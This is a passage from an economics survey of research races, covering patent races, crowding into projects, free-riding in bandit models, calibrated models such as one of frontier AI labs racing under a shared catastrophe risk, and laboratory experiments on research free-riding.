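| 60% | 50% | 1.957 |
| 100% (winner-take-all) | 46% | 1.962 |

The wait is shortest without patent protection, but minimising it would require the weaker firm to switch even earlier, at a belief of about 67%. Stronger patents delay the breakthrough, as Das and Klein argue, but only by about eight days, so even a large difference in when a firm changes methods may have little effect on when the breakthrough comes. The model also assumes that firms do the same amount of research whatever the patent rules, so it can't be used to test whether weaker patents would reduce that amount.

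Adjusting the winner's share does not always produce the cooperative optimum. Das and Klein cite a model by Wong (2018) in which each firm's technology may or may not work, independently of the other's, and one firm's technology is more promising. At every level of patent protection, either the firm with the less promising technology quits too late or the other firm quits too soon.

### Crowding into the same projects

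Researchers also choose which approach to try, and their choices may be too similar. Suppose that Ada and Ben can both use a conventional approach that has a 50% chance of working. If both use it, they succeed or fail together, and they split a prize of 100 if they succeed, so each expects 25. Ada could instead try an unusual approach that has an independent 30% chance of working, while Ben uses the conventional one. They would split the prize if both approaches worked, so Ada would expect only 22.5. She therefore chooses the conventional approach.

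If Ada switched to the unusual approach, the chance of a discovery would rise from 50% to 65% and the pair's joint payoff from 50 to 65. She would lose 2.5, but Ben would gain 17.5 because he would more often succeed alone. In this example, Ada tries the unusual approach only if its chance of success is above one-third, although any chance above zero would make the switch worthwhile for the pair.

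Dasgupta and Maskin prove a more general version of this result. A researcher who moves away from a rival's approach increases the chance that the rival will succeed when the researcher fails. This benefits the group but not the person who moves, so competitors choose projects that are too closely related. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, unusual projects either cost more or are less likely to succeed. If approaches were equally good and differed only in how closely they were related, risk-neutral researchers would spread out as much as is best for the group. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise find that neither firms nor society cares about the correlation between projects for its own sake.

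Competition can also make firms take too much risk. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a firm whose rival will produce something of quality between 4 and 5, with all values equally likely. The firm can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6. If the winner's prize equals the quality of the better product, the wider range raises the firm's expected prize by about 0.28 but the expected quality of the better product by only 0.22. The other 0.06 comes out of the rival's expected prize, so the firm may pay more for the wider range than the gain in quality justifies.

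The result does not hold for every kind of risk. Dasgupta and Maskin's proof requires very good outcomes to be sufficiently likely. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee find that how firms' choices differ from the social optimum depends on the skewness of the possible outcomes. This may help explain why Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that firms take too little risk.

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) models firms choosing among many possible approaches to a problem, when exactly one will work and nobody knows which. Several firms try the cheap approaches, while fewer try the expensive ones. In the model, a merger reduces duplication, but it also reduces the variety of approaches that firms develop, so they may miss the one that works. More intense competition increases that variety.

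Researchers can crowd into the same problem as well as the same approach. Suppose that Ada and Ben must choose between a problem worth 100 and another worth 60. Each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and costs nothing. If both work on the more valuable problem, each expects 37.5 and the pair expects 75. If one of them moved to the other problem, the pair would expect 80, but the one who moved would expect only 30, so both stay.

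Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) find the same kind of crowding in a model of a whole research economy. Too many resources go to the problems with the highest returns, so researchers solve those problems too soon. Researchers keep moving to the better problems until crowding removes the advantage of working on them. All the research together is then worth only as much as if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

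The most valuable project does not always attract too many people. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) identifies two distortions that can pull firms in different directions. Firms race towards easy, less valuable projects because a rival might finish them first. They also choose difficult projects when they can keep a larger share of the value. An industry may therefore produce too many small improvements or too many radical inventions.

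Larger rewards do not necessarily correct these choices. If a sponsor doubled both prizes, Ada and Ben would both still choose the more valuable problem. To persuade one of them to move, the sponsor would have to raise only the smaller prize, from 60 to more than 75, which requires knowing the value of a problem that nobody is working on. Bryan and Lemus show more generally that any policy that corrects the direction of research must depend on inventions that firms could have made but did not. Patents and ordinary prizes reward only the inventions that firms make. In an earlier abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted, they warn that such policies may leave society worse off than no policy.

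## How discounting, the number of researchers and the prize change the gap

The loser's payoff largely determines whether researchers put in too much or too little effort. The size of the gap also depends on how patient they are, how many there are and how much a breakthrough is worth. Changing one of these can widen the gap by one measure and narrow it by another.

### Winner-take-all races

Take the patent race with running costs, in which an arrival rate of *k* costs *k*²/2 a year. For *n* researchers, a discount rate *r* and a prize *P*, the earlier conditions reduce to

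(*n* − ½)*k*² − ((*n* − 1)*P* − *r*)*k* − *rP* = 0

in equilibrium and

(*n*/2)*k*² + *rk* − *rP* = 0

at the cooperative optimum. The baseline has two researchers, a discount rate of 0.1 and a prize of 1. Each of the other rows changes one of these.

| Case | Equilibrium effort | Optimal effort | Ratio | Share of optimal joint payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 17% |
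| Discount rate of 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.3 | 4% |
| Three researchers | 0.81 | 0.23 | 3.6 | 26% |
| Prize of 2 | 1.36 | 0.40 | 3.4 | 21% |

A researcher who wins gains the whole prize, but the group gains only the time saved. All three changes affect how much that time is worth. If the rivals have a combined arrival rate of *a*, the prize they would eventually have won is worth *Pa*/(*a* + *r*) today. Apart from savings on research costs, a success now therefore adds only a fraction *r*/(*a* + *r*) of the prize to the group's payoff. At the equilibrium efforts in the table, this fraction is 13% in the baseline, 55% with the higher discount rate, 6% with three researchers and 7% with the larger prize.

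The same fraction appears in Whitmeyer's more general model if rivals succeed at a constant rate. In his formula, the planner's benefit from an earlier breakthrough is proportional to the discount rate, other things equal, but the firm's benefit is not.

Impatience raises both equilibrium and optimal effort because delay reduces the prize's value more, but it raises optimal effort much further. At very high discount rates, both approach 1 and the gap disappears. As the discount rate approaches zero, optimal effort approaches zero, since a patient pair should work slowly to keep costs low. In equilibrium, each researcher still chooses about 0.67 because the other might win first, and the pair wastes a third of the prize.

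Adding a third researcher lowers the optimal effort per person but raises the optimal combined rate from 0.54 to 0.68. Costs rise with the square of effort, so three people can reach a given combined rate at a lower total cost than two. In equilibrium, each person's effort rises instead, for the reasons Lee and Wilde gave. With a very large number of researchers, the group spends about half the value of the prize trying to win it.

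Doubling the prize changes the ratio of equilibrium to optimal effort by as much as halving the discount rate. Both efforts are exactly twice as high for a prize of 2 at a discount rate of 0.1 as for a prize of 1 at a rate of 0.05, so the ratio is the same. Everyone works faster for a larger prize, so the breakthrough is expected sooner and extra effort saves less time. In an example by Doraszelski with a prize of 0.23 and a discount rate of 0.05, the firms choose an effort of 0.167, while the optimum is 0.085. The ratio is about 2, the same as for a prize of 1 at a discount rate of 0.22.

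### Paying up front

If firms pay for their research at the start, as Loury (1979) assumed, a firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of the combined arrival rate times the chance that any firm has succeeded by then. A firm that does more research raises both, but its share grows only by reducing the other firms' shares.

When firms are very patient, the date of discovery hardly matters to them and they compete almost entirely over who wins. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that if the arrival rate is also proportional to spending, the race is equivalent to a Tullock contest, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With *n* identical firms, total spending in equilibrium is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, which is half with two firms and 90% with ten, while the cooperative optimum is close to zero.

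Letting firms see earlier investments makes this worse. If three firms invest in turn and each sees the total so far, together they spend 79% of the prize, compared with 67% if they all choose at the same time. The first firm invests the most and expects the highest profit.

Effort levels can move differently when firms pay up front than when they pay running costs. With an up-front cost of *k*²/2, raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 1 lowers equilibrium effort from 0.50 to 0.42, because firms pay now for a prize that comes later, but raises optimal effort from 0.26 to 0.35. At the lower discount rate, adding a third firm reduces equilibrium effort from 0.50 to 0.46 and optimal effort from 0.26 to 0.20. The ratio of equilibrium to optimal effort still moves in the same direction as with running costs.

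### Equal sharing

When researchers share the prize equally, the discount rate has little effect on the proportional gap. In the running-cost race, two researchers who share a prize of 1 choose 56% of the optimal effort at a discount rate of 0.1 and 54% at a rate of 1. With a prize of 2, they choose 57%. In Doraszelski's second example, where the winner and loser each receive 0.23, researchers also choose 56%.

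A researcher who gets half of everything also gets half of the gain from finishing sooner. Discounting changes the group's gain and the researcher's half of it in much the same way. Adding another researcher cuts each one's share to a third, and equilibrium effort falls to 43% of the cooperative optimum.

Making research more productive can also raise or lower firms' effort, depending on the reward for losing. Reinganum finds that firms always work harder in response if the innovator's payoff is large enough relative to the imitator's. With two firms, it must be at least about 1.36 times as large. If it is smaller, firms may do less research early in the race, when a rival still has plenty of time to succeed.

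### How much research free-riders forgo

In the model of Keller and colleagues, free-riders stop at the belief where a lone researcher would stop, instead of at the lower cooperative one. The group forgoes the research it would have done between those two beliefs.

From the stopping beliefs derived earlier, the odds against the project when *N* cooperating researchers stop are

(*r* + *Nλ*)(*g* − *s*)/(*rs*),

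where *λ* is the arrival rate, *s* the yearly income from safe work and *g* the average income from a sound project. Setting *N* to 1 gives the odds at which a lone researcher stops. Dividing the first by the second cancels *g* and *s*. Since each researcher-year without success multiplies the odds by e^*λ*, the research forgone, in researcher-years, is

(1/*λ*) ln[(*r* + *Nλ*)/(*r* + *λ*)].

These figures apply when the starting belief is at or above the belief at which a lone researcher would stop. With an arrival rate of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.1, two researchers forgo 2.55 researcher-years, three forgo 4.2 and ten forgo 9.7. At the same arrival rate, two researchers would forgo 3.5 researcher-years if they were almost perfectly patient, but only 0.8 if their discount rate were 1.

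A larger prize does not change the amount of research forgone, because it extends lone and cooperative research equally. If a sound project pays 3 a year instead of 2, both last 3.5 researcher-years longer.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the group abandons a sound project in equilibrium, divided by the same probability at the optimum. In the two-person example it is 0.5/0.3, which matches the ratio of the 33% and 20% chances of missing a sound project found earlier. For very patient researchers the fraction approaches *N*, so ten of them would be almost ten times as likely to abandon a sound project in equilibrium as at the optimum.

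The formula leaves out the slowdown before research stops, which also gets worse as the group grows. A group of two stops working full time when its belief falls to 43%, a group of three at 46% and a group of ten at 49%. Keller and colleagues show that once researchers are working part time, each one's expected payoff doesn't depend on the number of colleagues. At a 40% belief, a researcher expects the equivalent of 1.09 a year with either one colleague or nine, while cooperation would give 1.16 with one and 1.30 with nine.

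### Other measures of free-riding

The difference between the two stopping beliefs doesn't track how much research is forgone. In the table, the arrival rate is 1, there are two researchers, safe work pays 1 and a sound project pays 2. The last column also assumes that the researchers initially think the project has a 50% chance of being sound and that they play the symmetric equilibrium.

| Discount rate | Lone stopping belief | Cooperative stopping belief | Difference | Researcher-years forgone | Yearly income lost per researcher |
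|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.417 | 0.038 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Very patient researchers continue until they are almost certain the project cannot succeed, whether or not they cooperate, so both stopping beliefs are close to zero. Very impatient researchers care only about current income and stop near 50% in either case. The difference between the stopping beliefs is largest at an intermediate discount rate of about 0.7. The small difference in the first row still represents a lot of research, because lowering the belief from 4.5% to 2.4% nearly doubles the odds against the project.

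The income lost also peaks at intermediate discount rates. Patient free-riders skip the most research, but they lose little income because they skip it when success is already unlikely, and delays matter little to them. Patient researchers lose much more in a winner-take-all race, where they spend money on speed that has little value to them as a group.

Some of these results depend on the form of the reward. In Keller and colleagues' model, the first researcher to succeed receives a lump sum. In the equal-split example from Wu discussed earlier, success only raises each researcher's future income, from 1 to 2 a year. The pair forgoes 1.10 researcher-years at a discount rate of 0.5 and 0.75 at a rate of 0.1, so patience reduces the amount forgone. A larger prize also reduces it. If success raised each income to 3, the pair would forgo 0.85 researcher-years at the original discount rate.

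### Why extra researchers can't create a gap

In Wu's model, a researcher deciding when to stop ignores the losers, whose incomes each change from *s* to *L* after a breakthrough, so each additional colleague adds *s* − *L* to the researcher's error. If *L* equals *s*, the error is zero for any number of colleagues. Extra researchers can therefore widen an existing gap but can't cause one.

Suppose the arrival rate is 1, the discount rate is 0.5, safe income is 1, and a breakthrough always adds 2 a year to the group's total income. The group should stop research when its belief falls to 25%, whatever its size. The table shows the belief at which it stops in equilibrium.

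| Effect of a breakthrough on each loser | Two researchers | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.5 a year | 20% or lower | 17% or lower | 14% or lower |
| No change | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Gains 0.5 a year | 33% | 50% | No research unless success is certain to be possible |

A larger reward for the winner can shrink the gap but can't remove it either. In Wu's equal-split example, raising only the winner's income from 2 to 4 a year would lower the equilibrium stopping belief from 50% to 17% and the optimal one from 25% to 12.5%.

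The patent race behaves similarly. If a third researcher joins the pair who split the prize 0.635 to 0.365, the winner still gets 0.635 and each loser 0.365. The original two are now more likely to lose, but losing is worth as much to them as staying in the race. All three choose an effort of 0.27, which is also their cooperative optimum.

### What stays fixed when another researcher joins

In that example, someone had to provide another 0.365 for the third researcher. If the three had to share the original prize of 1, the optimal arrival rate would be 0.23, and achieving it would require giving the winner about 0.485 and each loser 0.258.

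The effect of adding researchers therefore depends on whether the total prize or the payoff per head stays the same. In Wu's equal-split example, two researchers share 4 a year after a breakthrough. If a third joins and the total remains 4, the group's gain falls from 2 to 1 and the optimal stopping belief rises from 25% to 50%, so the group should do less research. Each researcher would receive only 1.33, which is too little for anyone to do research even if they were certain that success was possible. If each researcher receives 2 instead, the group's gain rises to 3 and the optimal stopping belief falls to 17%, so the group should do more research, while the equilibrium stopping belief stays at 50%.

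Wu's model has a fixed total prize, which is the natural assumption when firms compete for one market. Keller and colleagues instead assume a fixed payoff per player, which suits their example of health authorities testing a drug.

### Directions of change

The table shows whether each change makes the gap larger or smaller, regardless of its sign. When researchers are added, the total prize stays constant under winner-take-all and equal sharing, and the payoff per head stays constant under pure free-riding (Keller and colleagues' model). In Wu's model, the group's gain and the effect on each loser stay constant when researchers are added, and a larger prize raises only the winner's income.

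| Model and measure | Lower discount rate | More researchers | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all race: ratio of effort to the optimum | Larger | Larger | Larger |
| Winner-take-all race: share of joint payoff lost | Larger | Larger | Larger |
| Equal sharing, success known to be possible: proportional shortfall in effort | Slightly smaller | Larger | Slightly smaller |
| Pure free-riding: research forgone | Larger | Larger | No change |
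| Pure free-riding: difference in stopping beliefs | Larger, then smaller | Larger | Larger, then smaller |
| Pure free-riding: payoff lost per researcher | Larger, then smaller | Larger | Larger, then smaller |
| Wu's model: difference in stopping beliefs | Smaller | Larger, or still zero if *L* = *s* | Smaller, or still zero if *L* = *s* |

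## Calibrated models that put a size on the gap

Most of the examples so far used round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. To estimate the gap in a particular race, economists calibrate a model. They choose its unknown inputs so that some of its results match known or assumed figures, then use the model to calculate results that nobody can observe, such as the cooperative optimum.

In the winner-take-all patent race with running costs, suppose two firms compete for a prize of 1, the breakthrough takes five years on average, and the cost of research is unknown. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the firms would choose this speed if an arrival rate of *k* cost 4*k*² a year. The average wait at the cooperative optimum would then be 6.9 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the cost that fits is 3.75*k*², and the optimal wait is 8.3 years. The estimated gap therefore depends on the assumed discount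 rate. Calibration also can't show that the model is right, and this model implies too much research whatever data it is fitted to.

### A race with a shared risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calibrates a model of three competing AI labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

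A catastrophe at any lab, such as losing control of an AI system, destroys the business of all three. A slower lab is exposed to this danger for longer, but it has more time for safety research, so it reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to avoid a catastrophe. In Gan's calibration, the benefit of the extra research outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces the risk. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and they would have no reason to slow down even as a group.

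This shared hazard is an externality that the classic patent-race models leave out. It is also the labs' only reason to limit their speed, since their payoffs include no direct cost of research. Without the risk of catastrophe, competing and cooperating labs would both go as fast as they could, so there would be no gap.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the race, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a total hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

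### When to accept another month

Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of development reduces the total hazard. A *V* of 8% means that the total falls by 0.08. Whether a month's delay is worthwhile also depends on four other quantities:

- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the discount rate per month.
- *κ* measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to commercial leadership by e^*κ*.
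- *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. If leadership is worth Π and each lab's business is worth *B* whoever leads, then *π* = Π/(Π + *NB*).

Suppose first that all the labs take a month longer. None of them gains or loses ground, so the delay costs the group only *r*, the value lost by waiting. It reduces the total hazard by *V*. The group should therefore accept the month if

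*V* ≥ *r*.

Now suppose only one lab takes a month longer. It still loses *r* by waiting, and its chance of winning also falls. When the labs are level, that chance is 1/*N*, and each month of delay lowers it by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying by Π and dividing by what the lab has at stake, *B* + Π/*N*, gives a proportional loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

The benefit is also smaller. Each lab accounts for one *N*th of the total hazard, so the delay reduces the total by only *V*/*N*. The lab accepts the month if

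*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*,

or, after multiplying by *N*,

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

In the calibration, *r* is 0.25%, *κ* is 0.075, and leadership is worth three times as much as a lab's business, so *π* is one half. If the business is worth 1, each of three evenly matched labs has 2 at stake, 1 from its business and 1 from a one-third chance of a prize of 3. If one lab delays by a month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, so it loses 0.05, or 2.5% of its stake. It loses another 0.25% by waiting. The lab gets only a third of *V*, the safety benefit it would get if all three slowed down, so it accepts the delay only if *V* is at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The group should accept the delay if *V* is at least 0.25%.

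### Why the labs go too fast

The labs stop slowing down when *V* falls to their threshold. In Gan's calibration, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months. In the cooperative optimum among policies that set the same share for every lab, they spend 0.06% and finish in 69 months.

The labs can make progress with such a tiny share because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. If the common rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best share would be 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47% instead of 6%. Most of the reduction in risk therefore requires a very long delay.

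Racing labs depart from the common rule for two reasons. They compete for leadership, which is a form of business stealing, and each lab ignores the danger its research creates for its rivals. Gan calculates what would happen if only one of these reasons applied.

| Forces at work | Threshold for *V* per month | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Catastrophe probability |
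|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and ignored danger | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Ignored danger only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs already take the danger to their rivals into account, removing the contest lowers the probability from 33% to 6%, which closes 39% of the same gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

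The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs a safety benefit three times as large to justify any given loss, including the loss of its chance at the prize. Neither order is more correct, so there is no single correct figure for the contest's share of the gap.

### More labs, fewer labs

With two labs, the threshold falls to 5.0% a month. Each lab uses 11% of its computing power for capability research, the race takes nearly 28 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With four labs, the threshold rises to 10.6%, and each lab uses 95%, the most it can after safety research. The race takes under 15 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 81%.

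Part of this increase comes from assuming that the total hazard at a given research share is the same for any number of labs. Each lab then accounts for less of the danger when another joins, so it has less reason to be careful. If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard to the total, the labs may do less research when a fourth competitor joins. The total probability of catastrophe still rises with each additional lab in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

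### Publishing everything

Gan also considers labs that publish every finding about capabilities immediately. All the labs then work from the same knowledge and finish together, so no lab can improve its odds by speeding up. When one lab does research, it brings the common finish closer by one *N*th as much as if all *N* labs had done it, and adds one *N*th as much hazard. Each lab therefore weighs an earlier finish against the added hazard exactly as the group would, and the threshold falls to *r*.

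This is surprising because sharing results led to free-riding in the bandit models. Free-riding doesn't occur here because research costs the labs nothing, so they save nothing by leaving it to others. If research used up money that a lab could otherwise keep, publication would probably replace some of the racing with free-riding. Gan also notes that real publication is slower and less complete than in the model, and that foreign rivals could read the findings.

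### Slowing down alone

If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% share alone, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule would bring. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If leadership were worth less than three times a lab's business, slight restraint by one lab would make the others speed up.

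Restraint can increase the danger if a competitor abroad keeps racing. In one calculation in Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the global probability of catastrophe is 80% when a leading country and a follower race. Limiting the leader's hazard raises it to 97%, and allowing the leader to use only older models for research raises it to 87%. The follower's contribution to the global probability rises from 13% to 47% under the hazard limit and to 36% under the older-models rule. Both policies still look beneficial if one considers only the leader, whose own probability falls from 75% to 65% under the first and to 68% under the second.

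Racing labs would partly offset a requirement to do more safety research by doing more capability research. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety research instead of 5%, the racing labs would increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same amount of safety research. Gan uses this result to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

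### What the calibration assumes

Of the 18 and 69 months being compared, only the 69 is a result of the model. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, then chooses *κ* to make this an equilibrium. At that speed, the model gives a *V* of 8.3%, but discounting and the ignored danger explain a threshold of only 0.75%. The other 7.5 percentage points must come from the contest, since nothing else in the model can account for them.

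At the fitted *κ*, a lab with a one-year lead over two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize. The calibration does not test whether that is realistic. If *κ* were half as large, the labs would spend 8% on capability research and take 29 months, with a 49% probability of catastrophe.

The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026. Both figures are judgments by people who study AI risk, not measurements. When Gan repeats the calculation with a probability of 25%, the racing threshold drops to 1.7% a month, which is about seven times the group's threshold instead of 33 times. The contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%, so the ignored danger becomes the larger cause.

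If the probability is below about 12%, no value of *κ* fits, because the labs would spend more than 50% on capability research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the right figure for his model should be higher because the model assumes a race at full speed. A reader who disagrees can still conclude that the labs go faster than they would under a common rule, but can't use the model to attribute that to the contest.

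The common rule also differs from the social optimum. It counts the labs' losses in a catastrophe but not everyone else's, which is a reason to go even more slowly. It also omits consumers' gains from earlier progress, which is a reason to go faster. Gan estimates neither of these effects, so his model can't determine how long society should want the race to take.

### Whether rivals can stop without a common rule

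In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and can't react to one another. At the common rule's 0.06%, each would gain by speeding up, so a voluntary agreement fails. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model rivals that can react. The papers are theoretical, not calibrated, but they show when a race with a shared risk can end without anyone enforcing a rule.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each permanently stops. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading technology is and disappears once both firms have stopped. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

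Suppose that development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%, and that the hazard increases as the technology advances. When both firms develop, their profits grow at 25%, so they would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 25% a year. A firm whose rival has already stopped gains the full 50%, so it continues until the hazard reaches 50%. Before that point, neither firm wants to stop first, because the other would continue. In equilibrium both stop when the hazard reaches 50%, twice the level at their joint optimum. They are willing to stop then because each can see the other stop and knows that the other will have no reason to continue.

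That reasoning may fail if firms learn of a rival's decision only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms continue until disaster strikes. With a shorter delay, both always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may continue past the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

Doubts about the rival's rationality are more dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is already high enough that both firms would gain by stopping immediately, but each fears that the other may be a type that never stops. If news takes an average of two years to arrive and each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational, both continue until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop immediately or never stop. Above 17%, a firm would be willing to stop first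 if it thought the other would otherwise keep going. The risk that two rational firms never stop then declines as each becomes more confident that the other is rational.

Faster news can prevent cooperation. At a trust level of about 8%, the firms can agree to stop at the same time if news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it arrives somewhat sooner, each firm prefers to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the average delay is below about seven months.

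The later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), changes two assumptions. Firms can now slow down, pause and restart, and there is a safe level of technology that rises steadily as safety research advances. Exceeding that level creates a hazard that continues, even during a pause, until safety catches up. Firms can avoid all danger by keeping pace with the safe level.

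Suppose that the safe level rises at half the firms' maximum speed, that the effects on profits are the same as before, and that the hazard is constant whenever the technology is beyond the safe level. Keeping pace with safety costs each firm half of its growth. If both firms do so, their profits grow by 12.5 percentage points a year less than if both went at full speed. If one does so alone, it gives up 25 points. The outcome depends on where the hazard lies:

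- Below 12.5% a year, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Both would earn more by racing, so in this range their behaviour isn't a failure to cooperate.
- Between 12.5% and 25%, racing and a safe pace are both equilibria, although both firms prefer the safe pace.
- Above 25%, a safe pace is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing isn't, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't.

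Cooperation is easier here than in the earlier paper because a firm that slows down can speed up again. The threat to resume the race deters a rival from breaking away, and a firm that has stopped permanently can't make that threat.

Faster safety research and a higher hazard both make a safe pace easier to sustain. Greater patience does too if the hazard grows with the distance from safety, because patient firms care more about the larger dangers later in the race. But in the winner-take-all patent race, patience widened the gap.

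Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same figures and a discount rate of 30% a year, firms can sustain a safe pace at a hazard of 15% only if they discover each other's progress within about 14 months. At a hazard of 20%, the delay can be as long as about four and a half years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

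The two papers reach different conclusions about how a higher hazard affects the race when risk persists after development stops, because they differ on whether stopping eventually makes firms safe. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard stays forever at the highest level it has reached. Firms then stop only if further development would raise the hazard quickly enough. Making the technology uniformly more dangerous prolongs the race, since firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research eventually removes the hazard if firms wait, so a higher hazard encourages restraint.

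### A model with the opposite sign

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, assumes a gap in the other direction. Its model, *GATE* (2025), simulates how investment in AI affects automation and economic growth. A single planner maximises the value of present and future consumption by choosing how much the world invests in computing hardware, hardware and software research, and other capital.

Epoch AI recognised that this planner would do more research than private firms do, because it counts the benefits to others who learn from a discovery. An optional setting, the "R&D wedge", therefore makes the planner underestimate what research achieves. At the default value of 8, the planner acts as though only an eighth of research spending had any effect, and so does less research than would be best for society.

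Users can set the wedge anywhere from 2 to 20, and Epoch AI says the right value is highly uncertain. Economists have tried to measure the difference between private and social returns to research, but the wedge for AI research also depends on how much of its value AI companies keep.

Gan's model and *GATE* are compatible because they measure effort against different optima and include different externalities. Gan's labs go too fast because they compete for a prize and risk catastrophe, and *GATE* includes neither effect. Research is too low in *GATE* because of its benefits to consumers, whom Gan's model leaves out. Labs could be going faster than is good for them as a group and still be doing too little of some kinds of research for society, such as work on cheaper hardware that every firm could use. Neither calibration can establish whether there is too much AI research overall, because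 the effects included in each model determine the direction of its gap.

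## Laboratory experiments

Calibrated models assume that people behave as the theory predicts. Experimenters can test this assumption because they set the payoffs and so know both the equilibrium and the cooperative optimum. They can compare participants' effort with the equilibrium to test the theory, and with the optimum to measure what the group loses. Participants may do more research than the theory predicts and still do too little for the group. None of the experiments below includes consumers or other outsiders, so none measures the gap from the social optimum.

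### Free-riding on a partner's results

*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) tested Keller and colleagues' model on 100 people in Sydney, who worked in pairs or groups of three. Each person played six games with an expected length of two minutes. A game could end at any moment, which had the same effect as discounting. Players could switch at any time between a safe option, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky one. The risky option had a 50% chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, and otherwise it paid nothing.

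All participants could see their partners' choices and results. In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or worthless for everyone, so participants could learn from their partners' results. In the other groups, whether each person's risky option was good or worthless was independent of the others', so partners' results didn't help.

At these payoffs, a lone researcher should stop when the believed chance that success is possible falls to 23%. Cooperating researchers should stop at 16% in a pair and 13% in a group of three. (Hoelzemann and Klein's table lists 10% and 5%, but their formula and payoff calculations both imply the higher figures.) In the best equilibrium, everyone works full time until the belief falls to 23%. In the Markov perfect equilibria available to the players, they take turns working before the belief falls that far.

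People with a shared project spent 59% of their time on research in pairs and 54% in groups of three. Given the random events in these games, the best equilibrium predicts 61% and 52%. The averages are close to these predictions, but only because people did too little research when they should have been optimistic and too much when they should have been pessimistic. The table shows the share of time people spent on research at different beliefs.

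| Belief that success is possible | Best equilibrium, shared project | Cooperative optimum, shared project | Pairs, shared project | Pairs, separate projects | Threes, shared project | Threes, separate projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 36% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| From 23% to about 35% | 100% | 100% | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Below 23% | 0% | 100% at first, then 0% | 51% | 66–70% | 33% | 76% |

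In the middle range, pairs with a shared project did about half as much research as the cooperative optimum requires. Free-riding explains only part of this shortfall, because people with separate projects also fell 22 percentage points short of working full time, even though they had nobody to free-ride on. The remaining 27 points of the pairs' shortfall are the effect of sharing information.

Sharing information also reduced research at beliefs above 36%, where free-riding doesn't benefit even a selfish player. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that people meant to free-ride later but misjudged when to begin. For pairs, research fell more between the top and middle ranges when they shared a project, which supports this explanation. Hoelzemann and Klein found no such difference for groups of three.

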